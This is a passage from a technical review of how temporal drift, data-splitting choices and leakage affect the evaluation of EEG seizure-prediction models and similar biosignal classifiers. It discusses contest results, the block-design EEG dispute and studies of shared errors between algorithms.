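The pooled ROC AUC also depends on which state the seizures happen in. If 90% of the preictal clips came from state B while the interictal clips were still split equally, the pooled ROC AUC would be 0.93, slightly better than within either state. A high value for a clip would then partly indicate that the patient is in the riskier state, which is useful to know but does not identify which hour in that state will end in a seizure.

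The move from A to B is a concept shift. A value of 2 is the preictal average in state A and the interictal average in state B, so with equal numbers of both labels, the chance that a clip with that value is preictal falls from 88% to 12%. If the model also had an input that identified the state, the risk for a given value in a given state would stay the same and only the frequency of each state would change, which is covariate shift. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on the model's inputs.

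A longer training period has limited benefit for the same reason. If both kinds of error count equally, the best single threshold on this feature for data from both states is 2. Averaged over the two states, it gives 26% false positives and 74% sensitivity, compared with 16% and 84% when each state has its own threshold. The model needs examples of both states and a way to tell them apart, such as the clock time for a daily cycle or a running average of the feature for a slower one.

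Yang and colleagues found results consistent with this in one dog. They split its recording, which spanned 476 days, into eight periods with one cluster of seizures each, trained a small neural network on all the data up to a given date, and tested it on the later periods. Networks trained without any data from four consecutive periods in the second half did poorly on those periods, but once the training data included the first of the four, scores on the other three were high.

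The choice of interictal clips also affected performance. When the researchers extended the interictal training data from day 85 to day 155 and then to day 175, the precision-recall AUC on the four later periods rose from 0.06 to 0.10 and then to 0.20. A control network with the same preictal clips as the day-155 version and about as many interictal clips, drawn from a different selection of days, scored only 0.03, so the amount of data does not explain the rise. However, this experiment covers one dog, and the researchers identified the groups mainly from the scores, so the scores cannot independently confirm that the states exist. The signal provides partial support, since one component of the features took similar values within a group and different values between groups.

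### When drift does no harm

Drift does no harm if the model does not use the part of the signal that has changed. For example, a slow change in average voltage does not change the power in higher frequency bands. Even a change in a feature the model uses may not matter, as with the stent user whose accuracy did not fall while his brain's response weakened.

Some drift improves performance. If the interictal average in the worked example fell by 2 while the preictal average stayed the same, the original threshold would give false warnings on only 0.1% of interictal clips, and the ROC AUC would rise to 0.998.

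The training data may already include the variation seen at test time, as three months of data do for a 28-day cycle. If the model's inputs also indicate the phase of the cycle, the cycle should reduce performance only slightly. A measured difference between training and test data is therefore not enough to show that performance fell, or that the difference caused any fall.

### Measured shifts and their link to performance

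In *Human Intracranial EEG Quantitative Analysis and Automatic Feature Learning*, Hussein, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) compared training data from the three NeuroVista patients in the second public contest with test data recorded much later. They found that the distributions differed in every patient, for both preictal and interictal clips, and suggested that medication may have changed the signal in the meantime. For Patient 1, they plotted how often each preictal voltage occurred at two electrodes, and the training and test curves differed. Their neural network reached an ROC AUC of 0.69 on this patient, compared with 0.89 and 0.94 on the other two.

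The study gives little evidence that the shift caused Patient 1's low score. All three patients had a shift, and the researchers did not report how large each one was. Patient 1 also had only 570 interictal training clips, while the others had more than 1,800 each. Her test data included 16 preictal clips, about as many as three seizures provide, and so few seizures could easily differ from the earlier ones by chance.

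If the difference is real, it rules out pure label shift, under which preictal clips would look the same as before. It could still be covariate shift or concept shift, which Hussein and colleagues treat as synonyms. Part of the difference may also come from the electrodes settling in. The contest data started one month after implantation to avoid this, but most features took longer than a month to level off.

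Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient graph convolutional networks for seizure prediction using scalp EEG*, tested a neural network that treats electrodes as connected points, using scalp recordings from 18 patients in a dataset of children with epilepsy. In one child, the training and test distributions clearly differed, and the ROC AUC was 0.82. In two others, the distributions matched, and the ROC AUCs were 1.00 and 0.99. The researchers conclude that this difference in distributions explains why the model works much better in some patients than in others.

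Three children are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the paper shows distributions only for one child with unusually variable results and two with nearly perfect ones. It doesn't show them for three other children, who had an ROC AUC below 0.82. For the patients with poor results, the researchers also point to other problems, such as seizures so close together that the interictal data between them were missing. They held out one part of each child's data at a time and trained on the rest, so some of the training data could be later than the test data. The differences they found between parts of a recording may or may not reflect the passage of time.

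Hospital records cover many more patients and years, so they allow a more systematic comparison. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) used 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in MIMIC-IV, a public database from one US hospital. The inputs were patient details, such as age and sex, and codes for diagnoses and procedures, rather than biosignals. The researchers first measured how much each year's data differed from every other year's, without using a predictive model. They then trained models on each year separately to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on all 12 years.

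Both analyses divided the years into two groups, with the boundary around 2014, close to when the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the standard list of diagnosis codes. Models generally did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the boundary. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the two groupings matched significantly on all six performance measures (p = 0.02 to 0.03). For a second type of model, 11 of 12 comparisons were significant. The death rate stayed stable, so there was no label shift, but the frequency of the codes and their relation to death changed.

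This is better evidence that shift and performance are correlated, but it rests on one break in 12 years. Anything else that changed at the hospital around the same time would fit the result equally well. The date of the break is also uncertain, because the database gives admission dates only to within three years. The researchers warn that the way they assigned single years may have made the break look sharper than it was, although an analysis using the original three-year groups reached the same conclusions. A new coding system also changes every patient's record at about the same time, while an EEG drifts separately in each patient.

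Simulations can show cause and effect because the researcher changes one property and keeps the rest fixed. In *Timesynth*, Haque, Elhabian and Pettine (2026) fitted wave formulas to real EEG, heart and pulse recordings and used them to generate artificial signals. They trained 11 models to forecast the next ten seconds of a signal from the previous five, then tested them on signals with frequencies above or below the training range. The largest shift was twice the width of that range, so a training range of 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, for example, would be shifted to 1.4 to 1.6 Hz or 0.6 to 0.8 Hz.

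The researchers measured how far each model's forecast was out of step with the true wave, in degrees of a 360° cycle, and compared it with a simple linear model's. On signals made of a single wave with a varying phase, PatchTST was 43° more accurate than the linear model when the frequencies matched the training data, but only 9° more accurate at the largest downward frequency shift. On more complex signals with two such waves, the best model went from 59° more accurate than the linear model to about 5° less accurate. At the extremes, no model was more than about 10° more accurate than the linear one.

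In this experiment, x is the past five seconds of signal and y is the next ten. The same formula links them at every frequency, so the change is close to pure covariate shift. The models still lost most of their advantage over the linear model, which suggests that they had learned the relationship only for the training frequencies. However, the linear model faced the same shift, so the smaller advantage does not show how much the other models' errors grew. The signals had only one channel, and the models forecast a waveform rather than seizure risk. Haque and colleagues based the size of the shifts on the width of the training range, so it is unclear how often a real patient's rhythms move that far.

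## Measuring the generalisation gap across time

A model usually makes more errors on later data than on its training data, but time causes only part of the difference. The model would also do worse on new data from the same months, because it has partly memorised its training examples. To measure the temporal generalisation gap, researchers have to separate these two effects, and whether they can depends on how they divide the recording into training and test clips.

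### Overfitting and the temporal gap

Take a model that an engineer has already trained. Let E_train be its error rate on its own training clips, E_early its expected error rate on new clips from the training months, and E_late its expected error rate on clips from a later period. The total gap is

E_late − E_train = (E_early − E_train) + (E_late − E_early)

The difference E_early − E_train measures overfitting, and E_late − E_early measures the temporal gap. Suppose a model gets 4% of its training clips wrong (E_train), 15% of new clips from the same months (E_early) and 25% of clips from the following months (E_late). The total gap is 21 percentage points, of which 11 are overfitting and 10 are the temporal gap. The temporal gap can also be negative, if clips from the later months are easier to classify.

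E_early is the hardest of the three to measure. A recording happens only once, so any clip held out from the training months is close in time to clips in the training set. If neighbouring clips are similar, the held-out clip is not really new to the model.

### Four ways to divide a recording

| Split | Where the test clips lie | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered among the training clips | E_early, usually too low |
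| Blocked | In whole stretches, with training data before and after | E_early, more accurately if the engineer discards the data next to each stretch |
| Chronological | All after the training data | E_late for one later period |
| Rolling | After the training data, with a cut-off date that moves forward step by step | E_late for many dates |

For a blocked split, the stretches have to be long compared with the timescale of the signal's slow changes. Holding out whole hours keeps clips from the same hour together, but if a feature has a correlation time of 20 days, clips a day apart still have a correlation of 0.95. If the stretches are very long, however, the signal may have drifted within the training period, and the blocked error then includes some of the effect of time.

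A rolling split shows how the error grows as the model ages. Yang and colleagues used one, training networks on all of a dog's data up to successive dates. The training set grows with each date, so a later network may do better simply because it has more data. Using a training period of fixed length avoids this.

The best estimate of the temporal gap is the chronological error minus the blocked error, with both models trained on the same amount of data. Subtracting the random-split error instead overestimates the gap. In the example above, where the true E_early is 15%, a random-split error of 6% would make overfitting appear to be 2 points instead of 11, and the temporal gap 19 points instead of 10.

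Even a well-designed comparison needs many seizures. If a model detects 8 of 10 seizures in the blocked test and 6 of 10 in the chronological one, sensitivity drops by 20 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is also about 20 points.

### How a random split hides change over time

A random split cannot detect drift, because the training and test clips come from the same months. It can also make a useless model look good, in four steps:

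1. Labels come in runs. The six ten-minute clips from one preictal hour all have the same label.
2. The background of the signal changes slowly. Electrode impedance, drug levels and sleep stage are nearly the same throughout the hour, but differ from one day to another.
3. A random split breaks up the runs. If 80% of clips go into the training set, a test clip has at least one of its five neighbours there more than 99.9% of the time.
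4. The model matches the test clip to its neighbours by their shared background and gives it their label, which is correct.

Suppose a feature has nothing to do with seizures and fluctuates with a correlation time of 20 days. Its values in two clips ten minutes apart typically differ by 0.026 standard deviations, compared with 1.41 for clips from unrelated days. With ten independent features like this, the training clip most similar to a test clip would almost always come from the same hour. A program that copied that clip's label would be right nearly every time. For test clips recorded six months later, no training clip would have closely matching feature values, and the program would do no better than chance.

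*Machine learning seizure prediction* (2023) used real EEG to test a common procedure in which researchers label short windows in groups that are close in time, then pick windows at random for validation. The experimenters trained a neural network on fake seizures unrelated to the biology and still obtained high accuracy on the validation data, where a sound test would have given a result near chance. The experiment does not show how much this procedure inflates any published score, although the experimenters suspect that many studies are affected.

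Another control uses recordings that contain no brain activity. For *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* (2025), researchers put a 64-channel EEG cap on a watermelon and recorded for more than an hour. They cut the recording into 40 one-minute trials, 30 seconds apart, to match the structure of DEAP, a widely used emotion recognition dataset, and gave each trial a random label. A model can learn these labels if segments of the same trial appear in both the training and test sets, because it can use whatever the segments share. When each trial is kept within one set, the model has no way to predict the test labels. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) concludes that learning labels from features shared within a trial can produce high accuracy in a range of tasks, including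 recognising emotions and identifying which picture a person is looking at.

### The dispute over block designs

The longest argument about this problem concerns a 2017 study of EEG recorded while people looked at pictures. Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could identify from a person's EEG which of 40 kinds of object they were viewing, with 82.9% accuracy, when chance was 2.5%. Six people each viewed 2,000 images for half a second per image. They saw all 50 images of each kind in a single 25-second block, and images from every block went into both the training and the test set.

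Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, argued that the network was recognising the block instead of the object. They showed that a single millisecond of signal, taken at a random moment while the image was on screen, was enough for about 93% accuracy. A sample that short cannot show how a response to a picture unfolds. When they filtered slow activity out of the original data, accuracy fell from 93% to about 30%.

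Their most direct test used new recordings in which the different kinds of object appeared in random order. Every classifier they tried performed at chance. They then gave all the images in each block the same arbitrary label, and accuracy without the filter was nearly perfect. Like the fake seizures, these labels were related only to the time of recording.

Li and colleagues also trained on five people from the original study and tested on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. This is weaker evidence because the test changes the person as well as the block, and a network that had learned to recognise objects might also fail on a new person.

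Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, the original researchers, replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They accepted that slow drift had inflated their first result because they had used unfiltered data by mistake. Using only fast activity, between 55 and 95 Hz, their original network reached about 22% accuracy, and a newer one, EEG-ChannelNet, reached 49%.

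They also tested their networks on the ten-second blank screens between blocks. If the networks were recognising the time, they should have assigned each blank screen to the block just before or after it. They did so in 4–9% of cases, compared with 5% expected by chance. The researchers attributed Li's results to recording sessions of more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks, compared with about four minutes in their own study. They argued that bored participants would stop attending to the pictures, leaving slow drift as the main signal.

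This defence has some weaknesses. The 49% comes from a test in which images from the same block appear in both the training and test sets. Filtering removes slow changes in voltage but not slow changes in the strength of fast activity, such as a gradual increase in muscle tension. The blank-screen test is not conclusive either, since switching from pictures to a black screen changes the signal and could prevent a match. Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random order and arbitrary block labels. With the same frequency range as Li's group, one network reached 19.6% when trained on each person separately. That is far below the 53% that Li's group obtained, but almost eight times chance even though the labels were meaningless.

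Li's co-workers then collected much more data without blocks. For *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2020), they showed one man 40,000 images in random order, over ten sessions across five months. The best of five classifiers was right 5.1% of the time, twice the chance rate, and three were at chance. In *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022), they argued that Palazzo's newer network did not solve the problem with the blocks.

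Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, made the task easier by averaging the responses to several images of the same kind. With 20 responses in each average, one existing network, EEGNet, reached 17.5%, while EEG-ChannelNet stayed at chance. They argue that this refutes the argument about boredom, since the sessions were similarly long and the data still contained information about the objects. The result shows that the participant was paying some attention, but shorter sessions might have produced a stronger signal. In a 2024 rebuttal, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues called the evaluation ineffective and unfair.

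The two groups still disagree about the newer network, but both accept that slow drift inflated the original 83%. An experiment could resolve much of the remaining disagreement by showing each kind of object in several short blocks, in a different order each time and with breaks, and holding out whole blocks for testing.

The dispute also showed that accuracy can be inflated even when training and test data come from separate recording sessions, if both sessions show the objects in the same order. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study by another group with this design. The EEG changes in similar ways during each session, so a network could identify the object from the time since the start. When the order differed between sessions, accuracy fell to chance.

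A chronological split of a seizure recording has a similar limitation, because the same times of day recur in the training and test data. A model might give a warning every morning because the patient's seizures tend to happen then. The warning could be useful, since the daily cycle is real, but a good score would not show that the model had found a sign of an approaching seizure.

### The two seizure-prediction contests

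Two public contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, provide the best-known figures for how well seizure prediction holds up on new data. *Crowdsourcing reproducible seizure forecasting in human and canine epilepsy* (Brinkmann, Wagenaar and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2014 contest, which used recordings from five dogs and two people. The contest drew 654 participants, and the best entry had an ROC AUC of 0.84. Afterwards, the organisers gave the top ten teams additional clips not used in the contest. Their performance fell by an average of 6.5%, with falls ranging from 0.3% to 20.2%.

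The second contest used recordings from three of the NeuroVista patients. Kuhlmann, Karoly and colleagues (2018), in *Epilepsyecosystem.org*, report a top ROC AUC of 0.81, which fell by 6.7% on a much larger set of held-out data. If that percentage is relative to the original score, the AUC fell to about 0.76, reducing its margin over chance (0.5) by about a sixth.

These apparently small falls do not measure the temporal gap. In the 2014 contest, the training clips came from the first half of each recording and the test clips from the second half, so the contest score already estimated performance on later data. Any drift between the two halves had lowered that score before the organisers released the additional clips. The 6.5% figure compares two sets of late data and does not involve E_early.

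The way the test clips were split also made the contest scores too high, independently of drift. Korshunova, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Towards improved design and evaluation of epileptic seizure predictors*, analysed the 2014 contest, in which they had finished ninth. The organisers divided the test clips at random into a public set, whose scores teams could see during the contest, and a private set, which decided the final ranking. Clips from the same hour could end up in both sets, so a team that adjusted its model to improve its public score was also adjusting it to clips recorded close in time to the private ones. The loss of this advantage may explain part of the later fall in scores.

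The additional clips were also a different mix. Only 48 of the 5,000 were preictal, or about eight seizures' worth. Dog 4 supplied 42 of these and Dog 1 the other six. Dogs 2 and 3 contributed only interictal clips, and Dog 5 and the two human patients contributed no clips. Many of the clips from Dogs 1, 2 and 3 were also recorded between the contest's test clips, so they were no further in time from the training data than the test clips were.

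The scoring method also makes the comparison harder. The contest ranked clips from all subjects in a single list, so a model's outputs had to be comparable across subjects. Korshunova and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks each of two subjects' clips perfectly but has a ROC AUC of only 0.75 on both together. To reduce this problem, the rules allowed teams to rescale each subject's predictions using all of that subject's test clips. An early prediction could then depend on clips recorded later, which is impossible for a device in use.

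Rescaling a model's outputs can even turn an improvement into a decline. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, scored 0.74 on the private clips and 0.84 on the additional ones. With its outputs rescaled, the same model scored 0.80 and then 0.66. This is probably because rescaling gave every dog the same average output, although Dogs 2 and 3 had no preictal clips in the additional data. Their interictal clips would then have ranked above some of Dog 4's preictal ones.

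Looking at each dog separately avoids this problem, because rescaling does not change the order of clips within one dog. Korshunova and colleagues first combined the public and private clips, then added the held-out clips, including those recorded later. They could do this for two dogs:

| ROC AUC | Neural network | Support vector machine | Linear discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1, contest test clips | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
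| Dog 1, with held-out clips added | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Dog 4, contest test clips | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Dog 4, with held-out clips added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

All six scores fell, by between 0.04 and 0.22. The researchers attribute the declines to non-stationarity, which would be expected to lower scores. The size of the declines is uncertain, especially for Dog 1, which had only one hour of additional preictal data. The second score for each dog also mixes contest clips with later ones, so performance on the later clips alone could be quite different.

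When Korshunova's group added only held-out clips from between the contest clips, most scores rose slightly. They attribute this to the added clips being close to the public set, on which they had tuned the models. For Dogs 2 and 3, all the added clips were interictal, so the scores may have risen only because these clips were easy to recognise as interictal.

Choosing the entry with the highest score also overstates its performance. If 100 equally good entries compete and the random choice of test clips shifts each score by about 0.02, we would expect the winner to score 0.05 above its true level and to lose that amount on new data even without drift. The fall in the second contest was about this size. The effect was probably smaller because real entries use similar methods and make similar errors, but it applies to both contests.

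The second contest included a stricter test, in which Kuhlmann and colleagues ran the leading algorithms through the stored recordings in time order, as if the data were arriving live (pseudo-prospective evaluation). For the same time in warning, average sensitivity was 1.9 times that of the original trial. This is good evidence that the algorithms had improved on the trial's, at least for these three patients. It does not show how much performance the algorithms lost over time, because that would require a comparable score from the training period.

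### Testing in time order

Korshunova and colleagues recommended using the earliest data for training, the next for tuning and the latest for testing. Not all studies follow this order. Carmo and colleagues' 2024 review found a severe lack of standardisation in how studies divided their data, how far ahead they forecast and how they measured success.

Carmo, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) released *SeFEF*, a free software framework for testing seizure forecasts. It uses a rolling split, so each model is trained only on data from before its test period. In the demonstration, the threshold for a high-risk forecast also came only from the training data, because a threshold chosen with knowledge of the test period would hide one of the main effects of drift.

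The researchers tested the framework on 993 days of data from six patients who wore a wristband that measured movement, pulse and sweating. They compared a model that used only past seizure times to find each patient's cycles, a model that used only the wristband signals, and a model that combined the two. The seizure-time model did best overall, although results varied widely between patients. A random split would have suited this comparison poorly, because the wristband models could have matched test windows to neighbouring windows in the training data.

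Testing in time order also uses up data, and one of the six patients had too little wristband data for even one split. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept, without statistical tests. The framework makes estimates of E_late more comparable between studies, but finding the temporal gap still requires a separate estimate of E_early.

### Later dates and new patients

A drop in performance on new patients is distinct from a temporal gap. Suppose an engineer trains a model on one patient's recordings from spring. Testing it on another patient's recordings from the same spring changes only the patient, while testing it on the original patient's recordings from autumn changes only the period. Testing it on a different patient's recordings from autumn changes both, and the result alone cannot show how much each change contributed.

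*Methodological Issues in Evaluating Machine Learning Models for EEG Seizure Prediction* compares random splits with a test that leaves out one patient at a time, and concludes that a good score on a random split does not guarantee good performance on new patients. This result matters for a device that a new patient can use immediately. For a device like NeuroVista's, which engineers fit to each patient, the relevant test uses later data from the same patient. Leaving out patients prevents a model from matching test clips to neighbouring training clips, but it provides little information about how such a device will perform months later.

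When every patient gives only one sample, researchers can still isolate the effect of time by testing on new patients from the training period and new patients from another period. Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Breath-Dx*. They used an electronic nose, a device with 17 gas-sensing channels, to analyse one breath sample from each of 1,234 people over 13 weeks. The aim was to recognise eight diseases, as well as healthy people. The researchers compared random splits with splits that kept whole weeks apart:

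| Group to recognise | Model | ROC AUC, random split | ROC AUC, separate weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | InceptionTime | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Hepatitis B or C | CatBoost | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | Graphormer | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Healthy people | Convolutional network | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Across all diseases and methods, the estimated average drop is roughly 0.05 to 0.12. No test patient appeared in the training data under either kind of split, so differences between known and unknown patients do not explain the drop.

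The test weeks were separate from the training weeks but not always later. For diabetes, the researchers trained the model on the last ten weeks and tested it on the first three. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, they tested on weeks 5 to 7 and week 11, with training data from earlier and later weeks. These blocked splits show how well a model copes with different weeks rather than how it performs as it gets older.

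Part of the drop also comes from leakage in the random split. Poddiakov and colleagues trained a model to estimate the day of a recording from the sensor data, and its median error was only two to three days out of 71. The diagnoses were unevenly spread over those days. For example, all the tuberculosis patients came from a second site in the last two weeks. With a random split, a model could therefore partly identify the disease from the date. Separating the weeks makes this harder, and the learned association may even make predictions worse. In the separate-week test, a simple linear model had an ROC AUC of 0.30 for fatty liver disease, so it usually ranked people with the disease below those without it. This could happen if the link between date and diagnosis reversed in the test weeks.

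The drift in this study came largely from the sensor. The model that estimated the date relied mostly on the signal's baseline level, and less on how the signal rose and fell in response to the breath. The researchers therefore think that some of the information about disease may be separable from the drift. They scaled each recording individually to reduce the effect of the baseline, but performance still dropped between weeks.

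## Evidence that different algorithms fail on the same stretches of data

The temporal gap measures how much performance falls after the training period, but not why. Müller and colleagues looked for the cause in the algorithms' errors. If two algorithms with very different designs fail during the same hours of a recording, the problem probably lies in the data or the labels rather than in either design. They interpreted such shared errors as a sign that the signal itself had changed.

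### Two networks and twelve individuals

The experiment covered the five hospital patients from Dresden, four dogs from the 2014 contest and the three NeuroVista patients from the second contest. For the hospital patients, the researchers trained on the first half of each recording and tested on the second half.

One algorithm was a small neural network that used hand-designed features. The researchers tried every combination of features, kept the one with the highest ROC AUC on a set of validation clips, and averaged 100 networks started from different random weights. The other algorithm was a convolutional network, which learns its own features by sliding short filters along the raw signal and adjusting them during training. The researchers settled its design on Dog 2 and used the same design for all the other subjects.

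Both networks beat chance in nine of the twelve individuals. On the dogs, they scored between 0.80 and 0.97, close to the contest's winning entry, which scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers suspected a ceiling on performance because the methods were so different but scored so similarly.

### How to measure shared errors

An ordinary correlation between the two networks' outputs would be misleading, because the outputs of two good predictors correlate even when their errors are unrelated. Suppose two methods have average outputs of 0.8 for preictal clips and 0.2 for interictal clips, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are unrelated between the methods. If 10% of the clips are preictal, the outputs have a correlation of 0.45.

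Müller and colleagues therefore compared errors. For clip k, let e₁ₖ and e₂ₖ be the distances between each network's output and the label, which is 1 for preictal and 0 for interictal. Each clip has a weight wₖ equal to the larger of its two errors, so clips that both networks get right hardly count. The weighted correlation is

c_w = M((e₁ − m₁)(e₂ − m₂)) / (s₁ s₂)

where M(z) = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ is a weighted average, m₁ = M(e₁) is the weighted average error of one network, and s₁ = √(M(e₁²) − m₁²) is its weighted standard deviation. The definitions of m₂ and s₂ are the same for the other network.

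| Individual | ROC AUC, feature network | ROC AUC, convolutional network | Correlation of outputs | Weighted correlation of errors (c_w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Patient B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Patient C | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Patient D | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Patient E | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Dog 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
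| Dog 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Dog 3 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Dog 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Patient 1 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Patient 2 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Patient 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

In seven of the twelve individuals, c_w is above 0.5. In three of the other five (Patients B, D and 1), at least one network ranked clips worse than chance, so there was little good performance to compare. Patient 3 is an exception, because both networks did well but their errors mostly fell on different clips.

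c_w can differ from zero even when the two networks' errors are unrelated. Clips on which at least one network did badly get more weight, which lowers c_w. If both errors are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, c_w is about −0.2. But if both networks make larger errors on preictal clips than on interictal ones, c_w rises even when they don't do badly in the same hours. The researchers allowed for both effects by shuffling each network's outputs among clips with the same label and recomputing the correlation for 5,050 pairs of shuffled predictions. The real c_w was higher than every shuffled value in all patients except B and 1.

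However, shuffling also removes the slow swings in the outputs, which makes chance agreement look rarer than it is. For 400 clips in random order, correlations between two unrelated series have a standard deviation of about 0.05. If each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one ten minutes earlier, the standard deviation is about 0.22. Patient 3's correlation of 0.20 could then easily be due to chance, but seven correlations above 0.5 are still hard to explain that way.

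### Removing the clips that one network gets wrong

The researchers also tested for shared errors by deleting every clip on which one network (A) had an error above a threshold, then recomputing the other network's (B's) ROC AUC on the remaining clips. Suppose B ranks 80 of 100 interictal clips below all the preictal ones and the other 20 above them, for an ROC AUC of 0.80. If A fails on the same 20 clips, deleting them raises B's ROC AUC to 1. If A fails on 20 unrelated clips, only about four of them will be among B's errors. Deleting them leaves about 16 badly ranked clips out of 80, so B's ROC AUC stays at about 0.80.

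In Dog 3, the ROC AUC rose as the researchers lowered the threshold and deleted more clips. Deleting the same number of clips at random left it almost constant. In Patient 1, the ROC AUC did not clearly rise until the threshold fell below 0.6.

The procedure requires the true labels, so it could not improve a real device. It also reflects the same correlation, so it is not independent evidence. The contrast with Patient 1 is less informative than it seems, because the convolutional network had an ROC AUC of 0.24 on her clips and so tended to rank them in the wrong order. Patient 3 is a better example of two working networks with largely separate errors.

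### Weak points in the experiment

For the five hospital patients, the researchers had too little data for a separate validation set, so they chose the features on the test data. They acknowledge that this inflates the feature network's scores, but accept it because they were mainly interested in the false alarms. Choosing features this way could also affect the false alarms, because it removes errors that depend on the choice of features and leaves those that persist whichever features are used, which the convolutional network is more likely to share.

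Patients B and E also had only six preictal test clips each, the number that one seizure provides, so Patient E's score of 0.97 and Patient B's score of 0.23 could each reflect a single unusual hour.

Several values differ between the preprint's text and its table. The text gives ROC AUCs of 0.79 and 0.74 for Patient A, a c_w of −0.07 for Patient 1, and a correlation of outputs of 0.80 for Dog 3, where the table has 0.71. For Dog 3, 0.80 is probably correct, because the paper states that this correlation is larger than c_w in every individual, which is true only with 0.80. These differences don't change the overall pattern, and the abstract of the peer-reviewed version by Müller and colleagues in *Clinical Neurophysiology* reports the same main results.

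### Combining eight contest algorithms

If good algorithms fail on different clips, combining them should help, because the correct ones can outvote the wrong one. Reuben, Karoly and colleagues tested this in *Ensembling crowdsourced seizure prediction algorithms using long-term human intracranial EEG* (2019) by combining eight leading algorithms from the second contest. Müller and colleagues cite the result in support of a ceiling on performance.

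For each of the 247 possible groups of two or more algorithms, Reuben and his co-authors trained a small neural network to combine the group's outputs into one probability. They repeated this with six settings of a parameter that limits overfitting, which made 1,482 versions. They trained the networks on the contest's private test clips and tested them on almost 60,000 held-out clips from the same three patients.

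The best single algorithm had an overall ROC AUC of 0.766, and the best combination reached 0.785. Only about 5% of the combinations beat the best single algorithm. Fifty-eight combinations did significantly better than a single algorithm with an ROC AUC of 0.762 before correction for the number of comparisons, but none did after it. The 0.785 is probably too high, because it is the highest of many scores on the same clips.

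This result is consistent with a ceiling on performance, but some of the contest entries were already combinations. One team had merged 11 algorithms from four people, so the scores of single entries may already include most of the benefit of combining. The combining network also had so little training data that it could easily overfit. Patient 1's entire contest test set contained 205 clips, and the private set was only part of it. A plain average of the outputs might have done as well or better.

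Patient 3 again stands out, because 25% of the combinations beat the best single algorithm for her, compared with 3% for Patient 1 and 1% for Patient 2. This would be expected if the algorithms' errors overlapped less in her recording, as the Dresden networks' errors did. But the best combination raised her ROC AUC only from 0.726 to 0.735, so less overlap was not enough for a large gain.

Reuben and colleagues limit their conclusion to these three hard cases, these algorithms and this training method. In the best NeuroVista case, the trial's own algorithm had predicted every seizure while being in the warning state only 3% of the time.

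### Missing information about time

The contest entrants could not use the time of day because their data had no timestamps. When Reuben and colleagues multiplied each algorithm's output by the probability of a seizure at that hour, the best single algorithm's overall ROC AUC rose from 0.766 to 0.802, nearly twice the gain from the best combination of algorithms. At least part of the apparent limit on performance was therefore due to this missing input. The best score from a single algorithm rose from 0.826 to 0.875 for Patient 2 but fell from 0.779 to 0.740 for Patient 1.

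The Dresden networks did not receive the clock time either. In Patient C, who had the highest c_w, the shared false alarms followed a clear daily rhythm. This rhythm is poor evidence for a difference between training and test data, because the training half of the recording covered about five days and included the same cycle several times. More likely, both networks had no way to distinguish a normal night from an approaching seizure.

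Müller and colleagues found no regular cycle in the other hospital patients with strongly shared errors, and concluded that daily rhythms cannot be the only cause. But Patients A and E each had less than three days' worth of test clips, so a longer cycle would not have been visible.

Sleep had caused similar problems for much older methods. In *Do False Predictions of Seizures Depend on the State of Vigilance?*, Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues (2006) examined false alarms in about 24 hours of recording without clinical seizures from each of 21 patients. They used the dynamic similarity index, which compares the current signal with a five-minute reference stretch, and mean phase coherence, which measures how closely the rhythms at two electrodes are synchronised.

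Ten of the patients also had scalp recordings from which the researchers could identify sleep. After they adjusted for time asleep, 86% of the similarity index's false alarms and 68% of phase coherence's occurred during sleep, although the excess was statistically significant only for the similarity index. The similarity index's reference stretch came from the start of the recording, so if the patient was awake then, sleep alone could make later brain activity look abnormal.

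The researchers then ran the similarity index with one reference from wakefulness and one from sleep, and counted an alarm only if both versions raised one within 30 minutes. False alarms fell from about 70 to 41. Sensitivity dropped from 88% with the waking reference alone to 65% with both, although the researchers report no major change. Some of the reduction in false alarms therefore came from the stricter rule rather than from accounting for sleep.

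### False alarms that may have been right

Müller and colleagues use the term "proictal" for a high-risk state that the brain can leave without a seizure. Algorithms that detect this state will raise alarms at the same times, and those alarms are labelled false if no seizure follows.

Suppose all preictal clips and 20% of interictal clips come from the proictal state, when seizure risk is high. Two algorithms that detect this state perfectly would each have an ROC AUC of 0.90 and make the same errors. More training data would not help unless the signal contained information about which proictal periods end in a seizure. This limit would exist even if the signal were stationary.

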